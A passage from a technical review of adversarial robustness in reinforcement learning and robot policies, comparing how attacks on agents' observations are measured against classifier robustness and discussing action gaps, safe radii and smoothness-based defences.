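The corresponding certificate for classifiers uses the same expression, but its proof doesn't work for an agent. An attacker who perturbs a single image must choose the perturbation without knowing what noise the defender will add. The noisy versions of the original image follow an isotropic Gaussian distribution, and the proof compares this distribution with the attacked one, which is shifted but has the same shape.

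An agent adds new noise at every step, and the attacker can see what happened at one step before choosing the next perturbation. In an episode with two steps and one observed number at each, the attacker can leave the first number alone, then shift the second up by B if the noise made the first high, or down by B if the noise made it low. On a plot of the two numbers, this moves the right half of the round cloud of points up and the left half down. The classifier's proof doesn't apply because it requires the cloud to keep its shape when it moves.

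Kumar and colleagues needed a new proof for attackers that adapt. They first showed that for every attacker that makes random choices, some deterministic attacker does at least as much harm. They then considered every combination of game and policy with the same p. In the worst of these, the attacker can do as much harm as the guarantee allows by spending the whole budget on one input value at the first step. This attack only moves the Gaussian cloud, so the classifier's formula also holds for agents, although its original proof doesn't cover them. In a particular game, an attacker may still gain a lot by adapting, but never enough to break the guarantee.

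Kumar and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, using 10,000 episodes to estimate each guarantee. In CartPole and in a version of Pong that ends after one point, or about 100 steps, the noisy agent's guaranteed reward was higher than the reward an ordinary agent got under attack. In full games of Pong, the guarantees weakened as the game got longer.

The length of the game also affects any comparison with a classifier. If an attacker spreads the budget B evenly over 100 frames, each frame gets a perturbation of size B/10, and over 10,000 frames each gets only B/100. A classifier's certificate allows the full budget on every image. If an attacker could perturb every frame by the full amount, comparing the two budgets directly would therefore overstate the agent's robustness. The agent's guarantee also has to cover games in which one early perturbation decides the outcome, and Pong isn't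 like that. When Kumar and colleagues attacked the noisy agents, they did much less damage than the certificate allowed for. They couldn't tell whether the guarantee was too conservative or their attack too weak.

### Counting changed outputs

The flip rate is the policy measure most like a classifier's error rate. It counts every changed action, whether or not the original was good, so a fair comparison should count every changed label, including labels that were wrong to begin with. The experimenter should also measure the flip rate on a fixed set of recorded observations. During a live attack, earlier changes of action affect which observations come next, so the flip rate would depend partly on where the agent had ended up.

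The ordinary flip rate doesn't work for many robots because their actions are continuous quantities, such as the distance to move an arm, and almost any perturbation changes them a little. Experimenters can instead measure how much the action changes, but a one-millimetre change may matter much more when a robot is grasping a needle than when it is approaching one.

Han, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *FlowScope*, found that errors in millimetres were a poor predictor of how well surgical robot policies would perform. They compared four policies with the same architecture and training demonstrations but different pretraining. On demonstrations kept out of training, all four averaged 0.30 or 0.31 mm of error per step. They then altered 400 recorded images in 12 ways, including blur, noise, changes in brightness and a square that hid part of the view, which added only 0.19 to 0.30 mm of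 error.

The policy with no pretraining and the one pretrained to predict how points in surgical videos move performed almost equally on both tests. The changes to the images added 0.20 mm of error for one and 0.19 mm for the other. On the real robot, the policy without pretraining picked up a needle in 54% of 50 trials, and the pretrained policy did so in 90% of 50. Han and colleagues suggest that the policies differ only when their own actions determine their next input, such as after a missed grasp. The offline test used states from the demonstrations, which contain few such moments, and it weighted every millimetre of error equally.

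The robot trials used unaltered images, so they didn't test which policy would be more robust to perturbations in a closed loop. But they showed that policies with nearly identical offline errors can perform very differently, so we can't assume that two policies with the same flip rate would lose the same amount of reward.

Even in real trials, the result depends on how much of the episode counts. Han and colleagues allowed up to three attempts at picking up the needle. A general-purpose robot model, π0.5, succeeded on the first attempt in 42% of trials, and the policy with no pretraining did so in 22%. But π0.5 never recovered from a failed first attempt, so it was still at 42% after three attempts, while the other policy had overtaken it and reached 54%.

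### Counting successful episodes

For tasks that a robot either completes or fails, the success rate resembles accuracy because each episode counts as 1 or 0 and the experimenter averages the results. Researchers who attack classifiers often exclude images that the network misclassifies before the attack, and experimenters could in principle exclude episodes that the robot fails without an attack.

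Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DMT-Attack*, report both versions. They generated natural-looking textures for objects such as tablecloths and searched for ones that would make a robot fail in the LIBERO simulations. These textures have no ε limit, so the results aren't directly comparable with those of small-perturbation attacks, but the scoring problem is the same. Let C be 1 if the robot solves an episode with a plain reference texture and 0 if it doesn't, and let A be the same for the attacked episode. Then

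success rate under attack = ΣA / N

attack success among solved episodes = ΣC(1 − A) / ΣC

where N is the number of episodes.

A policy's overall success rate can rise under a perturbation that also makes it fail episodes it had solved before. With the plain texture, a policy called OpenVLA-OFT solved 18 of 30 episodes in one group of tasks. With a natural texture that nobody had optimised to cause failures, it solved 20, so its success rate rose from 60.0% to 66.7%. It solved 8 of the 12 episodes it had originally failed, but failed 6 of the 18 it had originally solved, which gives an attack success rate of 33.3%.

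Leaving out the cases that failed before the attack is safer with a classifier than with a robot. An ordinary classifier gives the same image the same label every time, so if the label changes, the perturbation must have changed it. A robot's success can vary by chance from one run to the next. Suppose a robot has a 60% chance of solving any episode, whatever the texture. If it repeats the episodes it solved the first time, it will fail about 40% of them without any attack. Repeating the unattacked episodes would show how many failures to expect by chance.

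Xia and colleagues used random textures as a partial check. With these, the robots failed an average of 19.7% of the episodes they had previously solved, across two policies and four groups of tasks. With optimised textures, they failed 57.9%. The 38-point difference is better evidence of the attack's effect than the 57.9% alone.

### Absolute and relative losses

Systems that start with different success rates are harder to compare. Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, tested several image encoders on a real two-armed robot with dexterous hands. An encoder turns a camera image into features that the rest of the policy can use. They trained the same kind of policy on top of each one, using demonstrations recorded under normal lighting, and later dimmed the lights. The average success rates over three tasks were as follows:

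| Encoder | Normal light | Dim light | Points lost | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP | 81.3% | 43.1% | 38.2 | 47% |
| MVP | 52.1% | 17.4% | 34.7 | 67% |
| Qwen3.5 ViT | 36.1% | 24.3% | 11.8 | 33% |

CAIP, the researchers' own encoder, has the highest success rate in dim light, but it also lost the most percentage points. MVP lost the largest share of its original success rate, and Qwen3.5 ViT lost the least by both measures. Sharma and colleagues call CAIP the most robust in absolute terms and argue that Qwen3.5 ViT had less room to get worse. Both points are reasonable if "robust" means likely to succeed in dim light, but Qwen3.5 ViT did best if it means little affected by the change in lighting.

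Each task had only 12 trials, so small differences could be due to chance. With Qwen3.5 ViT, the robot's success rate at turning on a lamp rose from 8.3% to 16.7% in dim light, which is one more success in 12 trials. Starting performance also matters when comparing policies with classifiers, because a policy that completes 40% of its tasks can't lose as many percentage points as a classifier with 95% accuracy.

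Losses are easier to compare when the systems perform about equally well before perturbation. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (Kim, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) compared six versions of a robot policy whose success rates on standard tasks were all between 90% and 95%. It then tested them on tasks changed in several ways, such as by moving objects or rewording the instructions. These are changes to the task rather than observation perturbations, but the share of performance kept is calculated the same way. The version with the highest success rate on the changed tasks, 66.3%, also kept the largest share of its original performance, 69.6%.

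Absolute and relative performance still ranked two of the six versions differently. One succeeded on 60.8% of the changed tasks and kept 65.3% of its standard performance, while the other succeeded on 60.2% and kept 65.8%. These differences are too small to matter, since success varied by more when Kim and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds. With similar standard performance across the versions, the choice of measure changed only the order of these two.

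### Putting returns on a common scale

Games and simulated robots often have scores rather than a clear line between success and failure. One way to compare them with classifiers is to normalise the return:

normalised return = (attacked score − floor) / (unattacked score − floor)

A normalised return of 1 means the attack did no harm, and 0 means it reduced the agent's score to the floor. With a floor of −21, the Pong agent whose score falls from 21 to 0 has a normalised return of 0.5.

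Raw scores can make an agent's performance look worse than it was. A Pong agent that scored −5 under attack after early adversarial training had regained 16 of the 42 points in the range, or 38%. That is not far below the 46% accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, but the attacks and budgets were different, so the comparison doesn't show which network was easier to defend.

Choosing the floor is harder in other tasks. It could be the worst possible score, the score of an agent that acts at random, or the score of an agent that always takes the worst action, which is the floor Korkmaz used. The Ant robot has no obvious worst score, because it can run faster or slower in the wrong direction. The choice of floor also matters for classifiers. If an attack halves a ten-class classifier's accuracy from 90% to 45%, it keeps 50% of its accuracy above zero but only 44% of its accuracy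 above random guessing.

### Which measure fits which claim

The right way to test whether a smaller perturbation can change a policy's output is to compare the policy's flip rate on recorded observations with the share of a classifier's labels that change, at the same several values of ε. For continuous actions, the experimenter must decide in advance how large a difference counts as a change. Return is a poor measure here because a changed action may barely reduce it or may even increase it.

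To test a claim about harm, an experimenter should measure the policy's normalised return, or its success rate if the task has a clear goal, under an attack designed to lower that measure, and compare it with the classifier's robust accuracy. Both systems should perform about equally well without an attack, and the experimenter should report how much they lose to random noise. To test the claim that policies are harder to train to be robust, the experimenter should give both systems a similar amount of defensive training, then compare how much each improves under attack and how much performance, if any, each loses without one. Either scale works for this second test if the experimenter uses it both before and after training.

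There is a good argument for measuring both classifiers and policies by return. Accuracy is the return from a one-step task, and people who use a robot care whether it finishes the job rather than how many of its actions changed. Normalised return puts both systems on one scale and includes every loss in the lemma.

Lost reward also depends on how the task is scored. A classifier that labels 99% of attacked images correctly, with independent errors, will label every image correctly in about 37% of batches of 100. If a tester passes only those batches, the classifier's score falls from 99% to 37%, even though the network is no more fragile than before. Many robot tasks are scored in a similar way, since one dropped object can fail the whole episode. Others let the robot try again, so most of its errors don't lower the reward.

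Return is therefore the better measure of whether a particular policy is safe to use in a particular task. The flip rate is better for testing whether policy networks are more fragile than classifier networks, because it leaves out the rules of the task.

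## How near-tied action values make decisions easy to change

If a DQN agent's two highest value estimates are almost equal, a small change to the input might reverse their order and so change the action. This could be why Huang and colleagues found DQN agents the most susceptible to attack of those they tested. But when two actions really are almost equally good, taking the worse one reduces the reward only slightly, so the decisions that are easiest to change may also matter least.

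### The action gap and the length of a time step

The action gap in state s is the difference between the two highest action values:

gap(s) = Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂)

where a₁ is the best action and a₂ the second best. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, used the gap to explain why agents often perform almost optimally while their value estimates are still far from correct. Rough estimates are enough when one action is clearly better, and when two actions are close, Farahmand points out, choosing the wrong one isn't a big deal.

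Gaps tend to be small because an action value assumes that the agent takes the action once and then returns to its usual policy. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski et al., 2016) illustrates this with an agent that repeatedly decides whether to eat cake. Abstaining gives no reward and leaves the state unchanged. Eating gives a reward of 1 but has a 50% chance of putting the agent in a bad state permanently. Eating once and abstaining ever after is worse than always abstaining by a small amount c, which is the action gap. An agent that eats at every opportunity loses c/(1 − γ/2), which is almost twice as much when γ is close to 1.

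Atari games run at 60 frames per second, and agents typically choose a new action every four frames. A wrong action therefore lasts a fifteenth of a second, and the agent can usually reverse it with its next action.

Shorter time steps make the gap smaller still. Suppose that the second-best action loses value at a rate of h(s) per second compared with the best one. If each action lasts Δt seconds, the gap is about h(s)Δt, and halving the time step halves the gap. (This fails if a single step decides something irreversible, such as a collision.)

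Bellemare and colleagues encountered near-tied action values when training an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal one kilometre away. Each step lasted a hundredth of a second, and a successful ride took 50,000 steps or more. They stored action values on a coarse grid. One cell covered a 36-degree range of directions to the goal, but a single step usually changed the direction by less than a fifth of a degree. With ordinary value updates, the early policies circled the goal forever. The researchers then changed the update so that if an action left the bicycle in the same cell, its value was calculated as if the agent would repeat it. This widened the gaps between action values, and the agent soon learned to reach the goal.

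Baird had earlier designed advantage learning for problems in continuous time. As Bellemare and colleagues describe it, the method has divided every gap by CΔt, where C is a constant, once learning has converged. A gap of h(s)Δt therefore becomes h(s)/C and no longer shrinks with the time step.

### Why a classifier's margins grow in training

Training usually pushes a classifier's outputs apart. Classifiers normally learn by minimising cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With two labels, the loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin, the correct label's raw score minus the other label's. The loss is 0.69 when m = 0, 0.13 when m = 2 and 0.007 when m = 5. A larger margin always lowers the loss, so training keeps widening the margin even after the network classifies an example correctly.

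Q-learning minimises the squared difference between the network's estimate Q(s, a) and a target, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. If the true values of two actions are 15.00 and 14.96, a perfectly trained network's estimates differ by 0.04, and a wider gap would be an error.

When two actions have nearly equal values, a small estimation error can change which one the agent picks. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats each estimate as the true value plus random noise. The agent then picks the worse of two actions whenever that action's noise exceeds the better action's noise by more than the gap between their true values. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the agent picks the worse action 39%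 of the time when the gap is 0.04 and 0.2% of the time when it is 0.4. Real networks probably do better, because they compute all the action values from the same internal features, and errors that the values share don't affect their order.

The argument from near ties doesn't apply directly to every policy. Algorithms such as A3C and PPO adjust the probabilities of actions, so two actions of nearly equal value can still have very different probabilities. A robot policy trained to predict which movement a human demonstrator made can use the same loss as an image classifier. Near ties might therefore explain why DQN agents are fragile, but they can't explain why policies in general would be more fragile than classifiers.

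### What an average gap of 0.04 means

Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used Double DQN, a version of DQN that reduces overestimates of value, to train an agent to play the Atari game Seaquest. The average action gap was 0.04 and the average value of the states the agent visited was about 15, so the gap was about 0.3% of the value. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) cite this gap in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*.

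Both numbers are the network's estimates of discounted return, not game points. Wang and colleagues list an average score of about 16,450 for Double DQN on Seaquest. Atari agents usually train with γ = 0.99 and rewards clipped between −1 and 1. If this agent did too, 0.04 is about what it would lose by collecting a reward of 1 four steps late, a delay of roughly a quarter of a second.

An average gap of 0.04 could mean that every state has a gap of 0.04, or that 96% of states have no gap and the other 4% have a gap of 1. Some games may be closer to the second pattern. Wang and colleagues note that in Enduro, a driving game, steering left or right matters only when a collision is imminent.

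How much the gaps between action values vary across states may matter more than their average size for learning too. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) investigated why agents learn poorly when the discount factor γ is low. Small gaps didn't explain the problem, whether measured in absolute or relative terms. The paper proposes instead that agents learn poorly because lower discount factors make the gaps vary more in size across states.

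The agent's gap of 0.04 and a classifier's margin of, say, 5 have different units, so their ratio doesn't show how much easier the agent's decisions are to change. Multiplying every reward by 100 would raise the gap to 4 without changing any decision. Dividing the gap by the state value doesn't solve the problem, because adding a constant to every reward in an endless task changes the state values but not the gaps. A fair comparison has to measure how far each system's input must move before its output changes.

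### The safe radius

Yang, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference*, provide a way of doing this. Their measure, CLEVER-Q, adapts a robustness score for classifiers called CLEVER. For each action a other than the best, let g_a(s) be the amount by which the best action's value exceeds that of a. Let L_a be the local Lipschitz constant of g_a, which is the most that g_a can change per unit of perturbation near s. A perturbation δ can then reduce the difference by at most L_a‖δ‖:

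g_a(s + δ) ≥ g_a(s) − L_a‖δ‖

The best action stays ahead of a as long as ‖δ‖ is smaller than g_a(s)/L_a. To be sure that no action overtakes it, we take the smallest of these ratios:

safe radius = min_a g_a(s) / L_a

Suppose a Seaquest agent is choosing among three actions, with made-up values and with perturbations measured in the ℓ∞ norm:

| Action | Q-value | Gap to the best action | Local Lipschitz constant | Gap ÷ constant |
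|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 15.00 | – | – | – |
| Left | 14.96 | 0.04 | 10 | 0.004 |
| Fire | 14.50 | 0.50 | 250 | 0.002 |

The safe radius is 0.002, so no perturbation smaller than that can change the action. "Left" is almost tied with "up", but "fire" sets the limit because the gap between its value and that of "up" can close much faster. A classifier with a margin of 5 and a Lipschitz constant of 2,500 would also have a safe radius of 0.002.

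A perturbation can change the agent's choice only if it changes the differences between action values. If it raised all three values by 1, the agent's estimates would be too high, but the agent would still choose to go up. This is another reason why a gap that is small compared with the state value is only weak evidence that the decision is easy to change.

The bound is conservative, since a perturbation larger than the safe radius may still leave the action unchanged. It also holds only within the neighbourhood where L_a is valid, and it ignores actions that tie for best, so the agent might still switch between them. In practice, Yang and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constants statistically, so a CLEVER-Q score estimates the safe radius but does not guarantee it.

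Yang and colleagues' results on CartPole suggest that the average CLEVER-Q score is a poor guide to the flip rate. They trained and tested DQN agents with FGSM perturbations on a random share of observations. With 10% of observations perturbed, the agent took the same action as it would have on clean observations at 62% of steps. With 20% perturbed, this fell to 10% of steps, but the average CLEVER-Q score barely changed, from 0.169 to 0.171. The score was computed on clean states, and because it is a lower bound, it gives little information about the effect of perturbations that exceed it.

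### When a small gap makes an action easy to change

The formula for the safe radius also shows that a small gap isn't enough to make a decision fragile. Halving the time step halves both the true gap in every state and the rate at which the gap changes from one state to another, so their ratio stays the same. A network that represented the true values perfectly would be no easier to fool at 30 decisions a second than at 15.

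Real networks have errors, and those errors needn't shrink when the gap does. Suppose the gap is 0.04 and its Lipschitz constant is 10, of which 2 comes from the true values and 8 from the network's errors. The safe radius is then 0.04/10 = 0.004. Halving the time step halves the gap to 0.02 and the true values' share of the constant to 1, but the errors still contribute 8. The constant is now 9, so the safe radius falls to about 0.002. Near ties therefore make decisions fragile when the network's errors are much more sensitive to the input than the true differences between actions are.

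There is limited evidence that a network can learn to ignore its input when the choice of action doesn't matter. Wang and colleagues' dueling network calculates the value of the state separately from the advantage of each action, which is how much better or worse the action is than the policy's average. Wang and colleagues mapped how strongly each output responded to each part of the screen in the game Enduro. The advantage output responded little to the screen when no cars were directly ahead, but it responded to a car that was close. With no cars ahead, both the gap between action values and its slope may have been small, so the safe radius was not necessarily small. However, the maps cover only two moments in one game, and Wang and colleagues didn't attack the network.

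### Whether changing a near-tied action costs anything

If two actions have equal values, switching between them doesn't reduce the expected reward. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) points out that, in general, a small gap between action values makes a wrong choice more likely but limits the regret. Perturbations can therefore change an agent's actions often while barely reducing its reward.

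Suppose the network's action values are exact on clean observations, and a perturbation changes the difference between any two of them by at most e. The perturbation can change the agent's action only in states where the best two actions differ in value by e or less, and the new action is worth at most e less than the best one. If e is 0.05 and 60% of the states the agent visits have a gap that small, the perturbation could change up to 60% of the actions, but the average loss in value would be at most 0.03 per step.

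Farahmand's theorem about errors in learned values rests on similar reasoning. It bounds the agent's loss by a constant times e^(1+ζ), where e is now the largest error in the estimated values and ζ (zeta) measures how rare small gaps are. If ζ = 0, halving the error halves the bound. If ζ = 1, halving the error also halves the share of states where it could change the decision, so the bound falls to a quarter of its size.

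A low cost per step can still add up. The action gap is small because the agent can make up for one wrong action, but an attacker who perturbs every observation can stop it from doing so. By the performance difference lemma, the costs at successive steps add up, with discounting. If each step costs 0.04 and γ = 0.99, the total is

0.04 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.04 / (1 − 0.99) = 4

The total of 4 is over a quarter of the Seaquest agent's average state value of 15, and about 2.5 of it comes from the first hundred steps. Shortening the time step doesn't reduce the total, because the agent makes proportionally more decisions. In the cake example, the agent that always eats also loses c at every step, but it has a 50% chance of leaving the table each time, so its total loss stays below 2c.

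The figure of 4 is an illustration, not a prediction for Seaquest. It assumes that the attacker changes the action at every step and that the average gap stays at 0.04 in the states the agent reaches under attack. If the agent ends up in dangerous states, the gaps could become much larger, as they must have when Behzadan and Hsu's CartPole agents dropped the pole after a few forced pushes.

The argument that changing a near-tied action does little harm also depends on the true values being nearly tied, not just the network's estimates. Suppose the true values of two actions are 15 and 12, and the network estimates them at 13.50 and 13.46. The estimated gap is 0.04, so the action might be easy to change, but the change loses 3 in true value. *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) analyses agents that rank actions using a predictive model and a learned state value.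 Its bounds allow for true ties between optimal actions, but a separate example shows that errors in the ranking scores can keep an agent's loss from falling to zero. These are errors in learning rather than perturbations of the input, but a perturbation can do more harm where the network's estimates are already wrong.

### Whether wider gaps make an agent more robust

If small gaps are a weakness, training the network to have larger ones might help. Bellemare and colleagues adapted Baird's method into a change to the Q-learning target, subtracting α[V(s) − Q(s, a)] from it, where V(s) is the highest estimated value in the state and α is between 0 and 1. This lowers the targets of all actions except the best one. In the exact solution, it multiplies every gap by 1/(1 − α), so α = 0.9 makes the gaps ten times as large without changing the best action.

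The change improved ordinary play. Bellemare and colleagues trained agents on 60 Atari games in which each frame had a 25% chance of repeating the previous frame's action instead of the chosen one. The modified agent did significantly better than DQN in 37 games and significantly worse in one. In a separate test on Space Invaders, its action gaps were much larger than DQN's and its value estimates were lower and more realistic.

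*Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022) shows that subtracting the extra term to widen gaps can delay convergence to the right values, and proposes subtracting it more selectively. In the paper's example, the selective version had a mean gap of 15.71, compared with 1.65 for ordinary updates. It converged faster than full advantage learning but more slowly than ordinary updates. "Robust" in the title refers to errors in learning, not to attacks on the agent's observations.

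Nagarajan and colleagues widened the gap between action values by changing the network. They added a final layer that lets all the actions in a state share a baseline value, so the rest of the network can mainly learn the differences between them. They measured the gap relative to the average action value because the new network's values were much smaller than DQN's. This relative gap grew in a large majority of 57 Atari games, and overall scores improved.

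Larger action gaps don't necessarily make these agents harder to attack. If training multiplies every gap by ten, it also multiplies the Lipschitz constant by ten, and the safe radius stays the same. Larger gaps help against errors of a fixed size, such as noise in learning. They would help against input perturbations only if the network's response to irrelevant input changes grew less than the gap did.

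The improvements in game scores were measured on unperturbed observations, so they can't show whether wider gaps make decisions harder to change. A direct test would train ordinary and gap-widened agents on the same games, then compare how often perturbations flip their actions and what returns they earn under attack. If the wider gaps came only from scaling up the action values, the flip rates should be about equal.

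### Finding the decisions that matter

The network's value estimates are an unreliable guide to how much return is lost when an action changes. Nagarajan and colleagues compared DQN's predicted returns with the returns it achieved, and found that the predictions were too high in all 57 games. That comparison covers only the actions the agent chose, so it doesn't show whether the network's estimate for the second-best action was accurate. An equal overestimate for every action also wouldn't affect the gap between the best and second-best values.

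Running a simulator repeatedly from a saved state gives an estimate of the true gap between two actions' values, which can be compared with the gap the network predicts. The same method can estimate the terms of the performance difference lemma. Small gaps take many runs to measure. If returns from the same state have a standard deviation of 2, it takes about 20,000 runs per action to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.02, half of the Seaquest gap. Using the same sequence of random events after each action can considerably reduce the number of runs needed.

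Forcing an action once at the start of each run measures how much an isolated error reduces the return. The experimenter should also force the inferior action for 5, 10 or 20 steps in a row to measure how much a persistent attack could reduce it. Actions that seem tied when forced for one step may lead to very different returns when forced for 20.

The experimenter can then call a state critical if the loss from a wrong action there exceeds a set threshold. In Enduro, the moments before a collision would be critical and most of the open road wouldn't. Reporting the flip rate separately for critical states would show whether an attack changes decisions that matter or mostly swaps equivalent actions. It would also reveal critical states where the network assigns nearly equal values to the top actions, so that a small perturbation might do a lot of damage. The check is worth repeating after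 adversarial training, since an agent could resist attacks by exaggerating the differences in value between actions, and its estimates would then overstate the loss from a wrong action.

The flip rate in critical states is more informative for comparing policies with classifiers than the overall flip rate, which also counts harmless changes of action on an empty road.

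## How smooth policies are, and what smoothing them achieves

Scaling up an agent's action values widens the gaps between them without making its decisions any harder to change. A more direct defence is to smooth the policy, which means making the network respond less to small changes in its input. Smoothing also helps to show why policies are fragile. If smoother policies keep much more of their return under the same attack, excessive sensitivity to the input probably caused the fragility.

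### What makes a policy smooth

For a policy with continuous actions, such as the torque of a motor, the usual measure of smoothness is the Lipschitz constant. This is the smallest number L for which

‖π(s₁) − π(s₂)‖ ≤ L‖s₁ − s₂‖

holds for every pair of inputs s₁ and s₂. If L is 4, a perturbation of size 0.1 can change the action by at most 0.4. The constant depends on the norm and on the units of the inputs and actions, so comparing two policies' constants makes sense only if the norm and units match.

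For a stochastic policy, we can compare the action probabilities before and after the perturbation. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute changes:

D_TV = ½ Σ_a |π(a | s) − π(a | ŝ)|

where ŝ is the perturbed observation. If an agent normally goes up with probability 0.7 and down with probability 0.3, and a perturbation changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1. Its largest possible value is 1.

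For a DQN agent, D_TV is 1 if a perturbation changes the action and 0 otherwise. The agent's action values change gradually, so smoothing the agent means making these values less sensitive to the input without shrinking the gaps between them.

### The actions around one Pong frame

Kos and Song mapped the actions their A3C agent chose for slightly altered versions of a single Pong frame. The map's horizontal axis shows how much of an FGSM perturbation was added, and the vertical axis shows how much of a random perturbation orthogonal to it was added. Because the policy was stochastic, they sampled seven actions at each point and coloured the point by the most common one.

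The map was fragmented, with small changes to the frame producing quite different actions, and it stayed fragmented after they merged actions that have the same effect. They then retrained the agent, once with random noise and once with FGSM perturbations. The new maps looked even more fragmented, but the retrained agents resisted FGSM better, including at budgets other than the one used in retraining.

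Some of the fragmentation may come from the sampling. If a policy gave one action a probability of 55% and another 45% at every point on the map, it would be perfectly smooth. The less likely action would still win about 39% of the seven-sample votes, so the map would look speckled. A map of the probabilities instead of the votes would avoid this problem. The maps also cover only one frame and two of the 1,764 directions in which a 42 × 42 image can change, and there is no matching map for a classifier. The maps suggest that this agent's choices were unstable, but they are weak evidence that policies are less smooth than classifiers.

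### From changed probabilities to lost return

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues named their setting, with its adversary ν and allowed perturbations B(s), the state-adversarial Markov decision process. Assuming that the adversary always reports the same false state for a given true state, they proved a limit on how much value it can take from a policy:

largest loss of value ≤ α · max_s max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} D_TV(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ))

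with

α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · max|R|

Here max|R| is the largest absolute reward the agent can get in one step. If no allowed perturbation changes the action probabilities in any state, the adversary can't do harm.

The bound is very loose for realistic discount factors. With γ = 0.99, γ/(1 − γ)² is 9,900, so α is 19,802 times the largest reward. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the return lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200. The bound is therefore informative only if D_TV stays below about 0.01 in every state. If a DQN agent's action changes in even one state, the bound on the loss is 19,802, which is 99 times the largest possible loss.

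The performance difference lemma explains where most of the slack comes from. The expected loss at each step is at most D_TV times the difference in value between the best and worst actions. If that difference never exceeds D, the total loss is at most

D_TV · D / (1 − γ)

With D_TV = 0.05 and D = 0.5, the limit is 2.5, compared with 990 from the original bound. But if one action could determine the whole outcome, D could be as large as 200, and the two bounds would be almost equal. Zhang and colleagues' bound has to cover such tasks because it uses no information about how much each action matters. It therefore supports smoothing a policy, but is too loose to usefully predict how much smoothing will help.

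### Penalising changes of action

Zhang and colleagues turned the bound into an extra penalty during training. For DQN, the training procedure looks for the perturbation of each state that does most to help a rival action overtake the preferred one, a\*. The penalty is

max{ max_ŝ max_{a ≠ a\*} [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a\*)], −c }

where c is a small positive number. The penalty stops falling once the preferred action leads by at least c under every allowed perturbation. The ordinary Q-learning loss still applies, so the network also has to keep its value estimates accurate.

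PPO agents for continuous tasks output an average action, μ(s), and add random variation to it. For these agents, the penalty is the largest squared change in μ that a perturbation can cause, relative to the variance of the random variation. Both the change and its gradient are zero at ŝ = s, so an ordinary gradient search can't move from there. Zhang and colleagues tried two solutions. One adds random noise to the search steps, though it may miss the worst perturbation. The other, convex relaxation, replaces the network with a simpler approximation that gives an upper limit on the change. This limit holds for every perturbation but can overstate the change.

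They tested DQN agents on Atari with ε = 1/255 under a ten-step PGD attack. Each cell gives the average score over 50 episodes without the attack, then with it:

| Training | Pong | Freeway | BankHeist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21 → −21 | 34.0 → 0 | 1,308 → 56 |
| Adversarial training on half the frames | 10.1 → −21 | 25.4 → 0 | 1,126 → 9 |
| Smoothness penalty, PGD search | 21 → 21 | 33.9 → 23.7 | 1,245 → 1,006 |
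| Smoothness penalty, convex relaxation | 21 → 21 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 1,235 → 1,232 |

The second row shows the earlier adversarial training defence, which had raised the attacked Pong score from −21 to −5 in its inventors' tests. In this test it didn't help under attack, and it halved the agent's score without an attack. The smoothness penalty prevented nearly all of the damage from the attack. When Zhang and colleagues attacked the convex-relaxation agents with 50 PGD steps instead of ten, the scores didn't fall further.

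The results on simulated robots were less complete. Here each attacked score is the lowest from five different attacks, and the penalty uses the noisy search:

| Robot | ε (ℓ∞) | Ordinary PPO | Adversarial training on half the steps | Smoothness penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 → 734 | 174 → 42 | 3,523 → 1,403 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 → 914 | −11 → −12 | 4,912 → 2,468 |
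| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 → 884 | 234 → 98 | 6,624 → 6,074 |

The comparison with adversarial training is a little unfair. The attack used in that training looked for false states with low estimated value. Zhang and colleagues explain that this is the wrong target, because the value of a false state is not the same as the value of taking, in the true state, the action that the false state prompts. Training against a better attack might have produced a better agent. But these agents could barely walk even without an attack, so the weak attack used in training can't fully explain their poor performance.

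Shen and colleagues proposed a similar penalty for continuous control in the same year. Nie, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations*, say it helps agents learn from less experience and resist perturbations. Zhang and colleagues say it was meant to improve generalisation rather than robustness, so Shen and colleagues' work is less direct evidence about attacks.

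### Networks that are smooth by construction

A penalty encourages smoothness at the states that come up in training, but the policy may still change sharply elsewhere. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) instead built networks whose Lipschitz constant can't exceed a chosen limit.

They first trained PPO agents to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. The ordinary policy had sharp boundaries where a tiny change in the pendulum's position or speed switched the torque from full power in one direction to full power in the other. A policy with a Lipschitz limit of 4 changed more gradually and scored −157, almost as good as the ordinary policy's −153. An attack with an ℓ₂ budget of 0.11 stopped the ordinary policy from keeping the pendulum upright, but made the smoother policy wobble only slightly. If the network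 outputs the torque directly, this attack can change the smoother policy's torque by at most 4 × 0.11 = 0.44, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The result is especially useful because Barbara and colleagues computed the attack to reduce the reward, not just to change the action. They also trained ten networks at each of several Lipschitz limits. Robustness improved steadily as the limit decreased, until a limit of 3 made performance worse.

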